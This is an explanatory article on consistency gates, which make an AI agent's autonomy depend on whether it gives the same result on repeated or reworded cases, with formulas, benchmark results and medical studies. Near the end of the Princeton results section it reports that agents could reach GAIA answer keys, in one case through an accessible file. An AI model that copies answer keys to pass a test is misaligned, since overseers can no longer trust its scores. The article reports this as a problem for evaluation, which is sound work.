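# Consistency thresholds as a condition for giving AI systems more autonomy

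## What a consistency gate is and why one is proposed

A consistency gate is a rule that withholds some independence from an AI system until the system has shown that it gives the same result when it is given the same case again. An organisation needs such a rule whenever it wants an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it look things up and take actions) to do work that a person used to sign off.

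*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that receives five refund requests with the same circumstances, under the same policy, and approves three but denies two. The paper points to the damage to the airline's reputation and to possible legal liability. A customer who is refused can also ask again and may get a different answer. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several of the same researchers count this inconsistency as a security weakness too, because the agent enforces the airline's rules only some of the time.

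The refund agent is an illustration, but real agents have behaved similarly in tests. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), agents ruled repeatedly on 50 compliance cases. The agent running on Sonnet repeated its decision on 41 cases, the one running on GPT-OSS on 43, and the one running on Qwen on all 50.

The question is whether the airline should let its agent pay refunds without a clerk's approval. While a clerk checks every ruling, the agent's inconsistency takes up some of the clerk's time. Without that check, chance partly determines who gets their money back.

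### Consistency, autonomy and the gate

Consistency is the degree to which a system gives the same result when the same case is repeated or reworded without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for repeated runs under identical conditions, and treat rewording as a matter of robustness (an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan"). A gate has to cover both, since customers word the same request differently.

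Anyone writing a gate must also define "the same result" as the same decision, the same sequence of tool calls, or both. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, the Sonnet agent repeated its decision on 82% of the compliance cases but its sequence of tool calls on only 44%. In three cases, the GPT-OSS agent called the same tools in the same order every time and still reached different decisions.

All of this compares a system with itself, not with an expert, a second system or the right answer. This narrower property is usually called self-consistency, but *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the same name for a method of getting better answers. The method prompts a model to reason step by step, samples many lines of reasoning for one question, and takes a majority vote over the final answers. One example question is about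 the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's single most likely answer was 40 miles, while two sampled answers reached the correct 25 through different reasoning. With 40 samples per question, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a set of grade-school maths problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

The method therefore depends on variation between runs, while consistency is the absence of that variation. A product that votes internally across several runs will look more consistent from outside than its underlying model, so a tester should know whether the test covers the product or the model.

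The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. A highly autonomous agent decides and executes alone, while one with little autonomy often pauses for approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent does on benchmarks, although most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. At the refund desk, how well the agent handles claims depends on the agent, but the airline decides whether to keep the clerk.

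A gate ties that decision to evidence. Organisations give human staff discretion and rely on professional responsibility, shared norms, career incentives and penalties to keep it within bounds. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts from the point that software agents don't respond to these as people do. It proposes that an agent's authority must stay justified by current evidence, operating conditions and the risk that stakeholders will tolerate. A consistency gate is a narrow version of this idea that uses one kind of measurement as the evidence and a threshold as the condition.

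### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A routine called the decoder then picks one token, usually by a random choice weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the most likely token.

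A language model can give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where one would expect identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which the company's engineers asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in eight.

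The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Servers process users' requests in batches, and in the fastest routines the order of addition depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. The rounding differences usually don't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied, a difference can change which one is picked, and all the later text builds on that token, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. An airline customer's refund could therefore in principle depend on how many other people were using the same server.

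Thinking Machines removed this source of variation with routines that keep the order of addition fixed, and got 1,000 identical texts. The routines are slower, and a separate benchmark job went from 26 seconds to 42 even after some tuning. The fix is also far from universal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still starts from the fact that one prompt can yield different text when it is run alone and when it is run in a batch.

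Agents add sources of variation beyond those in the model. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces them layer by layer, also using a refund dispute as its example. The agent may retrieve different documents, a tool may time out, or a database row may change. In one run, the agent may ask the customer a clarifying question, in another it may check the account first, and in a third it may recommend escalation. Each step changes what the agent sees next. Fixing the random seed (the number that initializes the model's random sampling) does not prevent differences caused by outside changes, such as an edit to a web page the agent reads.

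Some variation is legitimate. If the order record changed overnight, Monday's approval and Tuesday's refusal may both be correct, so a fair test for a gate has to replay the same documents and tool outputs each time. An engineer can also remove the numerical variation without improving any of the rulings, in which case an agent that wrongly refuses a claim will refuse it five times out of five.

### Gating a system and gating a decision

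A system gate grants a level of autonomy to a whole system. The airline would run its agent several times over a few hundred old claims and, if its consistency score met the threshold, let it pay refunds alone. *Soei* (2026) proposes a similar gate for coding agents, with five levels running from suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level for a class of tasks by meeting that level's evidence requirement, and drops back automatically when later tests or production data show a metric past its limit. The required evidence concerns verified claims and traceable records more than repeated runs, but a consistency score could serve the same purpose.

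A decision gate checks each case separately, letting the system act when its repeated answers agree and passing the case to a person when they don't. The airline would have the agent rule on each claim five times before paying anything. If all five rulings approve the claim, the airline pays; if they split three to two, the claim goes to the clerk. The idea goes back to a side finding by Wang and colleagues that the share of samples agreeing with the most common answer correlated strongly with accuracy on the maths problems. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

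The threshold can also depend on how severe the action is. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent may take an action *a* on its own only if the probability that *a* meets every condition on it is at least α(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the action's severity and α never falls as severity rises. Agreement between runs would be one rough way to estimate that probability. Approval in four out of five runs might then be enough to release a $40 refund but not a $4,000 one.

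A system gate scores an agent on past cases but does not identify which future claims the agent will decide inconsistently. An agent that agreed with itself on 95% of the test claims will therefore also handle claims like the other 5% unattended. A decision gate can catch those claims, but it multiplies the computation by the number of runs. It also misses some by chance, since an agent that approves a particular claim 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of approving it five times in a row. Neither design catches an error that the agent makes every time.

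### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

Any consistency gate depends on a claim about how consistency relates to safe autonomy. The claim may be that consistency is necessary, so no system without it should act alone; that it is sufficient, so any system that passes can safely act alone; or that it is only evidence, which raises or lowers the estimate of safety.

The refund case is the best support for the claim that consistency is necessary. If the policy allows only one correct ruling on a claim, an agent that splits three to two between approval and refusal was wrong at least twice in five. Consistency doesn't show that the rulings are correct, since an agent could refuse a valid claim all five times. Nor does inconsistency show error where several results are acceptable, as when a travel agent books a different but equally good flight each time. The claim is therefore plausible for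 cases with one right answer and for cases where equal treatment is itself the requirement. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives warranty coverage, explanations of company policy to new staff, and financial disclosures as examples of such cases.

The claim that consistency is sufficient for more autonomy is much harder to defend. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents in organisations, requires demonstrated technical support, an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk, and permission under law, contract and policy. None of these establishes the others, and a flawless consistency score is at most part of the technical support.

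The evidential claim is more modest, but someone still has to show that consistent systems cause less harm, and by how much. Under this claim, a long clean record on other measures might make up for a failing consistency score, which nothing could do if consistency were necessary.

### The Princeton proposal

The clearest proposal for a gate of this kind comes from Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability, which includes consistency, had improved far less than accuracy. They suggest that an organisation could require an agent to meet minimum consistency and safety thresholds before it moves from a sandboxed pilot to production, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service. They also recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy. An inconsistent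 suggestion is an annoyance when a person reviews the output, but if the output is the final action, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be, in their words, "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system".

In this proposal, "safety" means only whether the agent keeps to stated constraints and how bad the breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and is catastrophic in the remaining 1%. A gate built on their advice would have at least two separate thresholds, so a high consistency score couldn't make up for a bad safety score.

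The recommendation in the letter to the standards body gives no figure. It ties thresholds to context, so a chatbot that handles money needs higher scores than an internal research assistant. The letter also recommends re-testing at regular intervals, because a model update can change reliability without changing accuracy. According to the letter, critical infrastructure will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which no agent came close to in March 2026. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formalizes the same rising scale, with more test scenarios and a higher pass threshold at each higher autonomy level. The paper treats this scale as an axiom of the design and leaves the actual numbers as engineering choices.

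The Princeton paper warns about the limits of its own proposal. Developers can optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying failures, which creates a false sense of security. An agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals that its user doesn't share. An organisation that treats reliability as a sufficient condition rather than a necessary one might use a good score to justify deploying too early. The paper recommends using the tests alongside human oversight, sandboxing and incident monitoring, not in place of them. It therefore treats reliability as a necessary condition, at least when taken as a whole.

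They also answer two objections. One is that greater capability will make the exercise redundant, since a model that is always right is always consistent. They agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but say it means little in practice below that, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time. If its failures all fall on the same tenth of cases, two runs of a case either both succeed or both fail, and the airline can identify the failing cases and exclude them. If every case fails one time in ten, two runs have different outcomes 18% of the time, and there is no group of failing cases to exclude. At 99% accuracy, however, outcomes can't differ more than about 2% of the time, and at 99.9% the limit is 0.2%. The objection therefore gets stronger as accuracy rises, and it may hold for narrow, well-specified jobs long before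 it holds in general.

It is unclear how soon that will happen, and *New Paper*, a companion essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, lists the timing among the ways they could be wrong. They expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, so they doubt a straight-line projection of their reliability trend, which would reach 100% in three years.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't return the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows one route may cope poorly when something blocks it. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and opposes deterministic inference in general. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users of their metrics can weight, exclude or reinterpret a dimension to suit the application. This reply works well as a defence of a measuring instrument but less well for a gate, because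 a deployer who can drop an inconvenient dimension can make the gate easier for their own agent to pass. For refunds the choice is easy, since nobody wants variety in who gets paid, but somebody other than the team waiting to launch the agent should probably make it.

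## How consistency is measured

A tester can give the airline's agent the same refund claim five times and compare the rulings, the sequences of tool calls, the computing costs and the messages to the customer. Each of these needs its own measure. Rabanser and colleagues give formulas for most of them, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

### The same outcome

Outcome consistency is high when an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. The tester runs each task several times, marks each run as a success or a failure, and works out the success rate *p*. The task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all *T* tasks:

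*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) × Σ (2*p*<sub>t</sub> − 1)²

An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 on it, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that never succeeds scores (2 × 0 − 1)² = 1, the same as one that always succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to measure repeatability separately from ability, so an agent that fails at everything would pass a threshold based on this score alone.

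The formula rescales the rate at which two runs of a task agree. If the success rate is *p*, two runs have the same outcome with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². At a 90% success rate, two runs agree 82% of the time, so the formula gives 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64.

Testers can only estimate an agent's true success rate from a handful of runs. Suppose an agent decides by flipping a coin and the tester runs it five times. Five runs can't split evenly, so the score can't be 0. A three-to-two split (chance 20 in 32) scores 0.04, a four-to-one split (10 in 32) scores 0.36, and five identical outcomes (2 in 32) score 1. The average is 0.2. In general, the average for a coin-flipping agent is one divided by the number of runs, so with three runs it would be 0.33. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, and a low score may be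 no better than chance.

The Princeton team corrected this formula after publishing their preprint. The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the paper's companion website, explains the mistake, which four readers had spotted. The old formula divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed at all, so the formula returned −0.25, which the software raised to 0. The old score was therefore in effect the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task would average 0.59 under the old formula and 0.71 under the new one, so whether it met a pass mark of 0.65 could depend on the version used.

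### Success on every attempt

Pass^k is the probability that a system succeeds on a task in all of *k* attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, it equals *p*<sup>k</sup>. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a probability of 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43, of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts. The similarly named pass@k is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. For the same agent and eight attempts, it is almost exactly 1. A programmer who can try eight versions of some code and keep one that works may care about pass@k, but an airline that pays claims based on every decision its agent makes needs pass^k.

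The tester computes pass^k for each task in a set and averages the results. At 90% accuracy, an agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks scores a pass^8 of 0.9, while one with a 10% chance of failing each attempt at any task scores 0.43. An agent that always fails scores 0, so consistent failure cannot meet a pass^k threshold. But pass^k mixes ability with consistency, so a pass^8 of 0.43 could also come from an agent that always solves 43% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

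Many answers can't be graded simply as right or wrong. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) uses Worst at k, a graded version of pass^k that measures the expected lowest score among *k* responses to the same case. Each model answered 60 clinical cases ten times. As *k* rose to ten, the score fell by about a third for MedGPT, a medical model, and by two-thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Some drop is inevitable, since the worst of ten answers can't beat the average, but a two-thirds drop means that a good typical answer gave little assurance that the next one would be good.

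### The same actions and the same cost

Two runs can reach the same ruling through different actions, or through the same actions in a different order, which makes it harder to audit how the agent works. Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency, or how similar the actions are from run to run, in two ways. For the mix of actions, the tester calculates each action type's share of each run and compares the shares between pairs of runs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no type of action in common. For the order of actions, the tester counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into the other's, and divides by the length of the longer sequence. In both cases the score is 1 minus the average over all pairs.

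Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy and pays in one run, then swaps the first two steps in the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two substitutions in three steps, so the score for the order of actions is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

A simpler measure is the number of different sequences of actions an agent takes when it repeats the same task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles. Depending on the model, ten runs of a question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences. The sequences tended to diverge early. With the Llama model, they diverged at the second step on about half of the questions.

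Resource consistency measures how steady an agent's resource use is across repeated runs. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to outside software, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The score is *e*<sup>−*v*</sup>, where *v* is the average of these ratios. A *v* of 0.25 gives a score of 0.78, and a *v* of 1 gives 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a data-analysis agent that uses 1,000 tokens and three tool calls on one run and 50,000 tokens and 47 calls on an identical request. That variation is a serious problem for a budget, even though the two runs might produce the same results.

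The team's documents differ on details that would change a score. The paper's formulas compare the actions of all runs, whereas Princeton's *Methodology* page, as it stood in March 2026, compares only those of successful runs. The page also takes the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which turns a score of 0.96 into 0.80. For resources, the paper counts only successful runs and the page counts all runs. An organisation that uses these measures as a condition for autonomy should specify which calculation it means.

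The overall consistency score weights outcomes, actions and resources equally. Two of the agents on Princeton's tracker have the same overall consistency, 0.77, but outcome scores of 0.85 and 0.69. The second agent makes up the difference with more consistent actions and resource use. That trade-off would be bad for the refund desk, so its gate should set a separate threshold for outcomes.

### The same answer to a reworded request

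Rabanser and colleagues measured what they call prompt robustness by having GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. The score is the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Most recent models lost little accuracy on customer-service tasks, but several lost a lot on open-ended research questions, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to search for different information.

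This ratio can miss changed answers. If an agent decides 80 of 100 claims correctly in the original wording and 80 in the new one, it scores 1, even if ten correct rulings became wrong and ten wrong ones became correct. In that case, one customer in five would have received a different ruling because of the wording. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the change in accuracy separately from the share of individual answers that change. A gate meant to ensure equal treatment needs the second figure, because it measures paraphrase consistency itself.

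The test also depends on rewordings that keep the original meaning. In one example from the Princeton paper, the original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The supposedly equivalent version is to find the population of Paris, which gives away the first step. Such errors make an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks look better than it is.

### The same meaning in free text

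A message to a customer can change its wording on every run without changing its content. Semantic entropy measures variation in meaning only. The tester samples several answers to one question and sorts them into groups that mean the same, usually with a language model that checks whether each answer implies the other. "Your refund is approved" and "We will return your money" would go into one group. If *q*<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

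*H* = −Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub>

When all the answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If four of five messages grant the refund and one refuses it, *H* is 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Five answers with five different meanings give 2.32. Low values mean high consistency, the reverse of the scores above. If the model's probabilities for its text are available, the tester can weight the groups by them instead of counting answers. Researchers mainly use semantic entropy to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

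*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) shows that measured consistency depends heavily on whether average scores, scores on individual questions or the answers themselves are compared. GPT-5.6 Sol answered two sets of clinical questions five times with the evidence supplied and five times searching for it as an agent. The standard deviation of its average score was at most 0.4 points out of 100. On the set that included images, the score on an individual question was the same in all five runs for only 70.5% to 73.4% of questions, depending on the method, and the answers were identical for 29.7% to 41.6%. Much of this last drop comes from wording, since the answers were free text that the graders mapped to standard labels. A gate that compared raw text would have failed the model on many questions where its answers meant the same thing.

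For agents, a difference in meaning at one step can grow over the steps that follow. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, add up the expected disagreement in meaning between two runs that start from the same point. They train a model to estimate this total at each turn, so a monitor can obtain a consistency score before the agent has finished. An early score would suit a decision gate, which has to act before the money is sent. The method reduced a measure of variation between runs in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark.

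### The Princeton results

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures, except semantic entropy, to their 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves a simulated airline customer and can change a booking database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. The paper describes five runs of every task, at temperature zero where the model supported it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't support that setting and ran on their defaults.

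The team found low outcome consistency across models, including recent ones. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which uses the corrected formula, outcome scores range from 0.58 to 0.84. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists 62.8% accuracy on GAIA and an outcome score of 0.60. By the arithmetic above, in more than a fifth of paired runs of the same question, one run succeeded and the other failed.

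Second, agents choose similar actions but vary their order. On GAIA, scores range from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order, and every agent scores higher on the mix. Some of this gap is built into the measures, because any change in the mix also changes the sequence, but actions can be reordered without changing the mix. The gap is still wide enough to matter to an auditor who expects identity checks to come before payments.

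The team also reports that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more. Another possible explanation is that some smaller models consistently fail, and the scores give this some support. Four agents share the highest outcome consistency score on GAIA, 0.84. Three of them solve between 68% and 80% of the questions. The fourth solves 12.9%, and its averages across the two benchmarks identify it as Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The team also says that some models probably scored as more consistent on GAIA's harder questions because they failed them every time.

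The τ-bench results show the same problem in more detail. The following scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome | Mix of actions | Order of actions | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.883 | 0.815 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.811 |
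| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.760 | 0.613 | 0.783 |

These numbers fit three runs per task, not the five in the paper. GPT-5.5's accuracy matches 62 successes in 78 runs, and its outcome score matches 26 tasks, five of them with mixed results. By the same calculation, GPT-5.2 had six mixed tasks and Claude 3 Haiku had seven. GPT-5.5 must then have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on at most three. Their pass^3 scores would be about 0.7 and at most 0.12. Their outcome scores of 0.83 and 0.76 reflect very little of that difference, since the gap between them comes from GPT-5.5 having two fewer mixed tasks.

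In late November 2026, Princeton's tracker still covered the same 15 agents. The newest, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were released in April or May, so the results don't cover the best models now on sale. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable overall than their predecessors, so later models may still be unreliable.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each model ran in only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) per benchmark. Running the models at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The scores also include some variation that the agent didn't cause, because GAIA agents browse a changing web and the simulated customer in τ-bench can phrase its replies differently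 from run to run.

An audit for the final version also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers, in one case through a file in a directory they had access to. The team closed the routes it found. An agent that copies an answer key is right every time, so such leaks raise consistency along with accuracy.

### Repeated clinical decisions

Medical researchers use "repeatability" for agreement under identical conditions and "reproducibility" for agreement when specified conditions, such as the user, change. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* applies both terms to language models and notes that most earlier work on diagnosis had measured only accuracy.

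Repeatability is highest on exam questions. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put 1,273 questions to 13 models three times each. Each model chose the same option in all three runs on at least 92.3% of questions, and some did so on all of them. Luna Decisions, one of the models that never changed an answer, was right on 89.08% of questions, so it also repeated all its mistakes. JEV chose the same option on 98.1% of questions, but gave that option exactly the same probability each time on only 45.1%. A hospital that lets a system act only above a certain probability could therefore let it act on a case in one run but not in the next, even though the answer is the same.

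Models can also be steady where doctors disagree. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models made each clinical decision ten times at temperature 1.0, which allows plenty of random variation. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on 82% of cases. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy of the decisions was zero. The median across a panel of physicians was 0.855, equivalent to a split of about 72 to 28. The models' variation was largely unrelated to how divided the physicians were. A rule that sent cases to a doctor when a model's runs disagreed would therefore have sent few of the cases that divided the physicians.

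Other tests of difficult judgements found much less stability. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* put four hospital cases with no clear right answer to several models five times in a row, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. Four cases are too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that consistency on exam questions doesn't carry over to every hospital decision.

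Averages can hide inconsistency, as they did in *ClinSeekAgent*. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested models on 54 cases in three rounds and scored each answer out of 15. GPT-5.1 had a middling average score, but its scores on the same case had a typical standard deviation of 2.69 points, nearly double that of the next most variable model. On one case, its scores differed by 11 points. The researchers considered a difference of 1.5 points clinically important, and only GPT-5.1's typical variation exceeded that.

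Comparisons across studies are much less informative. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, a review of AI advice on cancer treatment, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses for 362 breast cancer patients were fully consistent, and another in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% consistent on head and neck cancer. The review suggests that stability varies with the model's architecture, but the two studies also covered different diseases and patients, so they can't show which of these factors caused the difference.

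### What each measure misses

Outcome consistency and pass^k depend only on whether each run succeeded. When a refund claim has two possible rulings, an agent that fails twice has given the same wrong ruling both times. But a GAIA question has many possible wrong answers, and an agent that gives a different one on every run still gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. Neither measure distinguishes harmless failures from serious ones.

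Trajectory scores leave out the details of each action. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared both the tools that agents called and the arguments, or values, that they passed to each tool. Agents scored 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order but only 0.69 for passing the same arguments. The variation in arguments had no significant link to task success in that test, but it would matter at the refund desk, where the amount is an argument and a trajectory score would count payments of $40 and $400 as the same action. Resource scores are even less informative about the decision, since an agent can spend the same amount each time and reach opposite rulings.

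*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may favour certain positions in a list of options. A paraphrase test can miss this bias, because a model that favours the second option will pick it however the question is phrased, and so look consistent. Shuffling the options exposes the bias, and *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* includes that test.

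Semantic entropy is only as accurate as the sorting of answers into groups. If the sorting model treats "refund within 7 days" and "refund within 10 days" as equivalent, the measure records no variation in what the airline promised. It also measures only what an agent writes, so it misses cases where an agent sends the same message twice but enters different amounts in the payment system.

Comparing the actions themselves would close several of these gaps. According to *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), earlier repeat-run studies in medicine scored a single output, such as an exam answer or a triage level. The paper instead compares the orders that clinical agents place across repeated runs, looking at what the orders contain, where the agents send them and whether they pass a fixed set of checks. For the airline, this would mean comparing the amount, the account that receives it and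 the payment system's response.

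## What agreement between runs says about correctness

If a refund claim has only one correct ruling and an agent rules differently in two runs, it made an error in at least one of them. If the rulings agree, the agent may still have made the same error twice.

### The least error that disagreement implies

Suppose two runs disagree on a share *d* of claims. Each disagreement includes at least one wrong ruling, so the two runs together make at least *d* errors per claim on average. If each run has an error rate of *e*, they make 2*e* errors per claim between them, which gives

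*e* ≥ *d*/2

An agent whose runs disagree on 10% of claims must get at least 5% of its rulings wrong. If the airline tolerates an error rate of 2%, it can reject this agent without paying anyone to work out the correct rulings. But it can't approve an agent based on agreement between runs alone, because a *d* of 0 is compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%. The Qwen agent repeated its decision on all 50 compliance cases, which doesn't show how many of those decisions were correct.

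The limit is slightly tighter if the runs are independent. Suppose the agent rules correctly on a claim with probability *a*. Two runs are both correct with probability *a*², and they can also agree on a wrong ruling, so the agreement rate is at least *a*². Accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. This also holds for averages over many claims, because the average of the squares is never below the square of the average. If runs agree on 82% of claims, accuracy is at most 90.6%, compared with 91% from the first formula.

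Psychologists have a similar rule for exams and questionnaires. In classical test theory, a person's score is the sum of a stable part and random error. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. Its validity is the correlation between the scores and whatever the test is meant to measure, such as later job performance. Random error correlates with nothing, so it weakens this correlation, and validity can't exceed the square root of reliability. For example, a test with a reliability of 0.49 can't have a validity above 0.7. But high reliability doesn't guarantee high validity. People give nearly the same answer each time they're asked their shoe size, and that answer is useless for predicting how well they will do a job.

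*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the same reasoning to pairs of opposite statements. If a model accepts both that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, it must be wrong about one of them, and a tester can see this without comparing the numbers. The airline could likewise ask in one run whether to pay a claim and in another whether to refuse it. The check misses a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those two answers don't contradict each other.

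### When disagreement equals the error rate

Under one condition, the rate of disagreement equals the error rate, rather than only setting a lower limit on it. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random details of their training, such as the starting values or the order of the examples. They compared how often the two networks disagreed about new pictures with how often each was wrong. The two rates nearly matched, though this wasn't guaranteed, since two networks with identical errors never disagree. On a set of small photographs in ten categories, networks that differed only in their starting values were wrong on 33.7% of pictures and disagreed on 30.7%. When the networks also learned from different pictures, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

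Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree equals their test error rate, on average over training runs, if the networks are jointly calibrated. Joint calibration means that when 80% of the networks give a certain label to each picture in a group, that label is right for 80% of the group.

Refund claims illustrate the proof. Suppose an agent approves each of 100 claims in 80% of runs. If the runs are calibrated, 80 of the claims are valid and 20 are not. Two runs disagree on a claim when one approves it and the other refuses it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. On average, a single run wrongly refuses 20% of the 80 valid claims and wrongly approves 80% of the 20 invalid ones. That makes 16 errors of each kind, so the error rate is also 32%. Under calibration, the correct rulings are distributed like the rulings of another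 run, so a run disagrees with another run as often as it disagrees with the correct rulings.

Jiang and colleagues note that the theorem covers repeated random predictions from one calibrated network as well as predictions from separately trained networks. It would therefore cover repeated runs of a refund agent if those runs were calibrated, but there are several reasons to expect that they aren't.

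The operator can change the disagreement rate, *d*, without changing what the model has learned. At temperature zero, with additions always done in the same order, every run is identical and *d* is 0, but the model still makes mistakes. Repeated runs of one model also use the same learned parameters, whereas separately trained networks can pick up different misconceptions by chance.

How developers train commercial models also affects how well agreement between runs indicates correctness. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled repeated answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped them by meaning. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is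 right only 60% of the time. It would predict its training text better if it gave that answer less often, so training tends to remove the excess. This works only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing.

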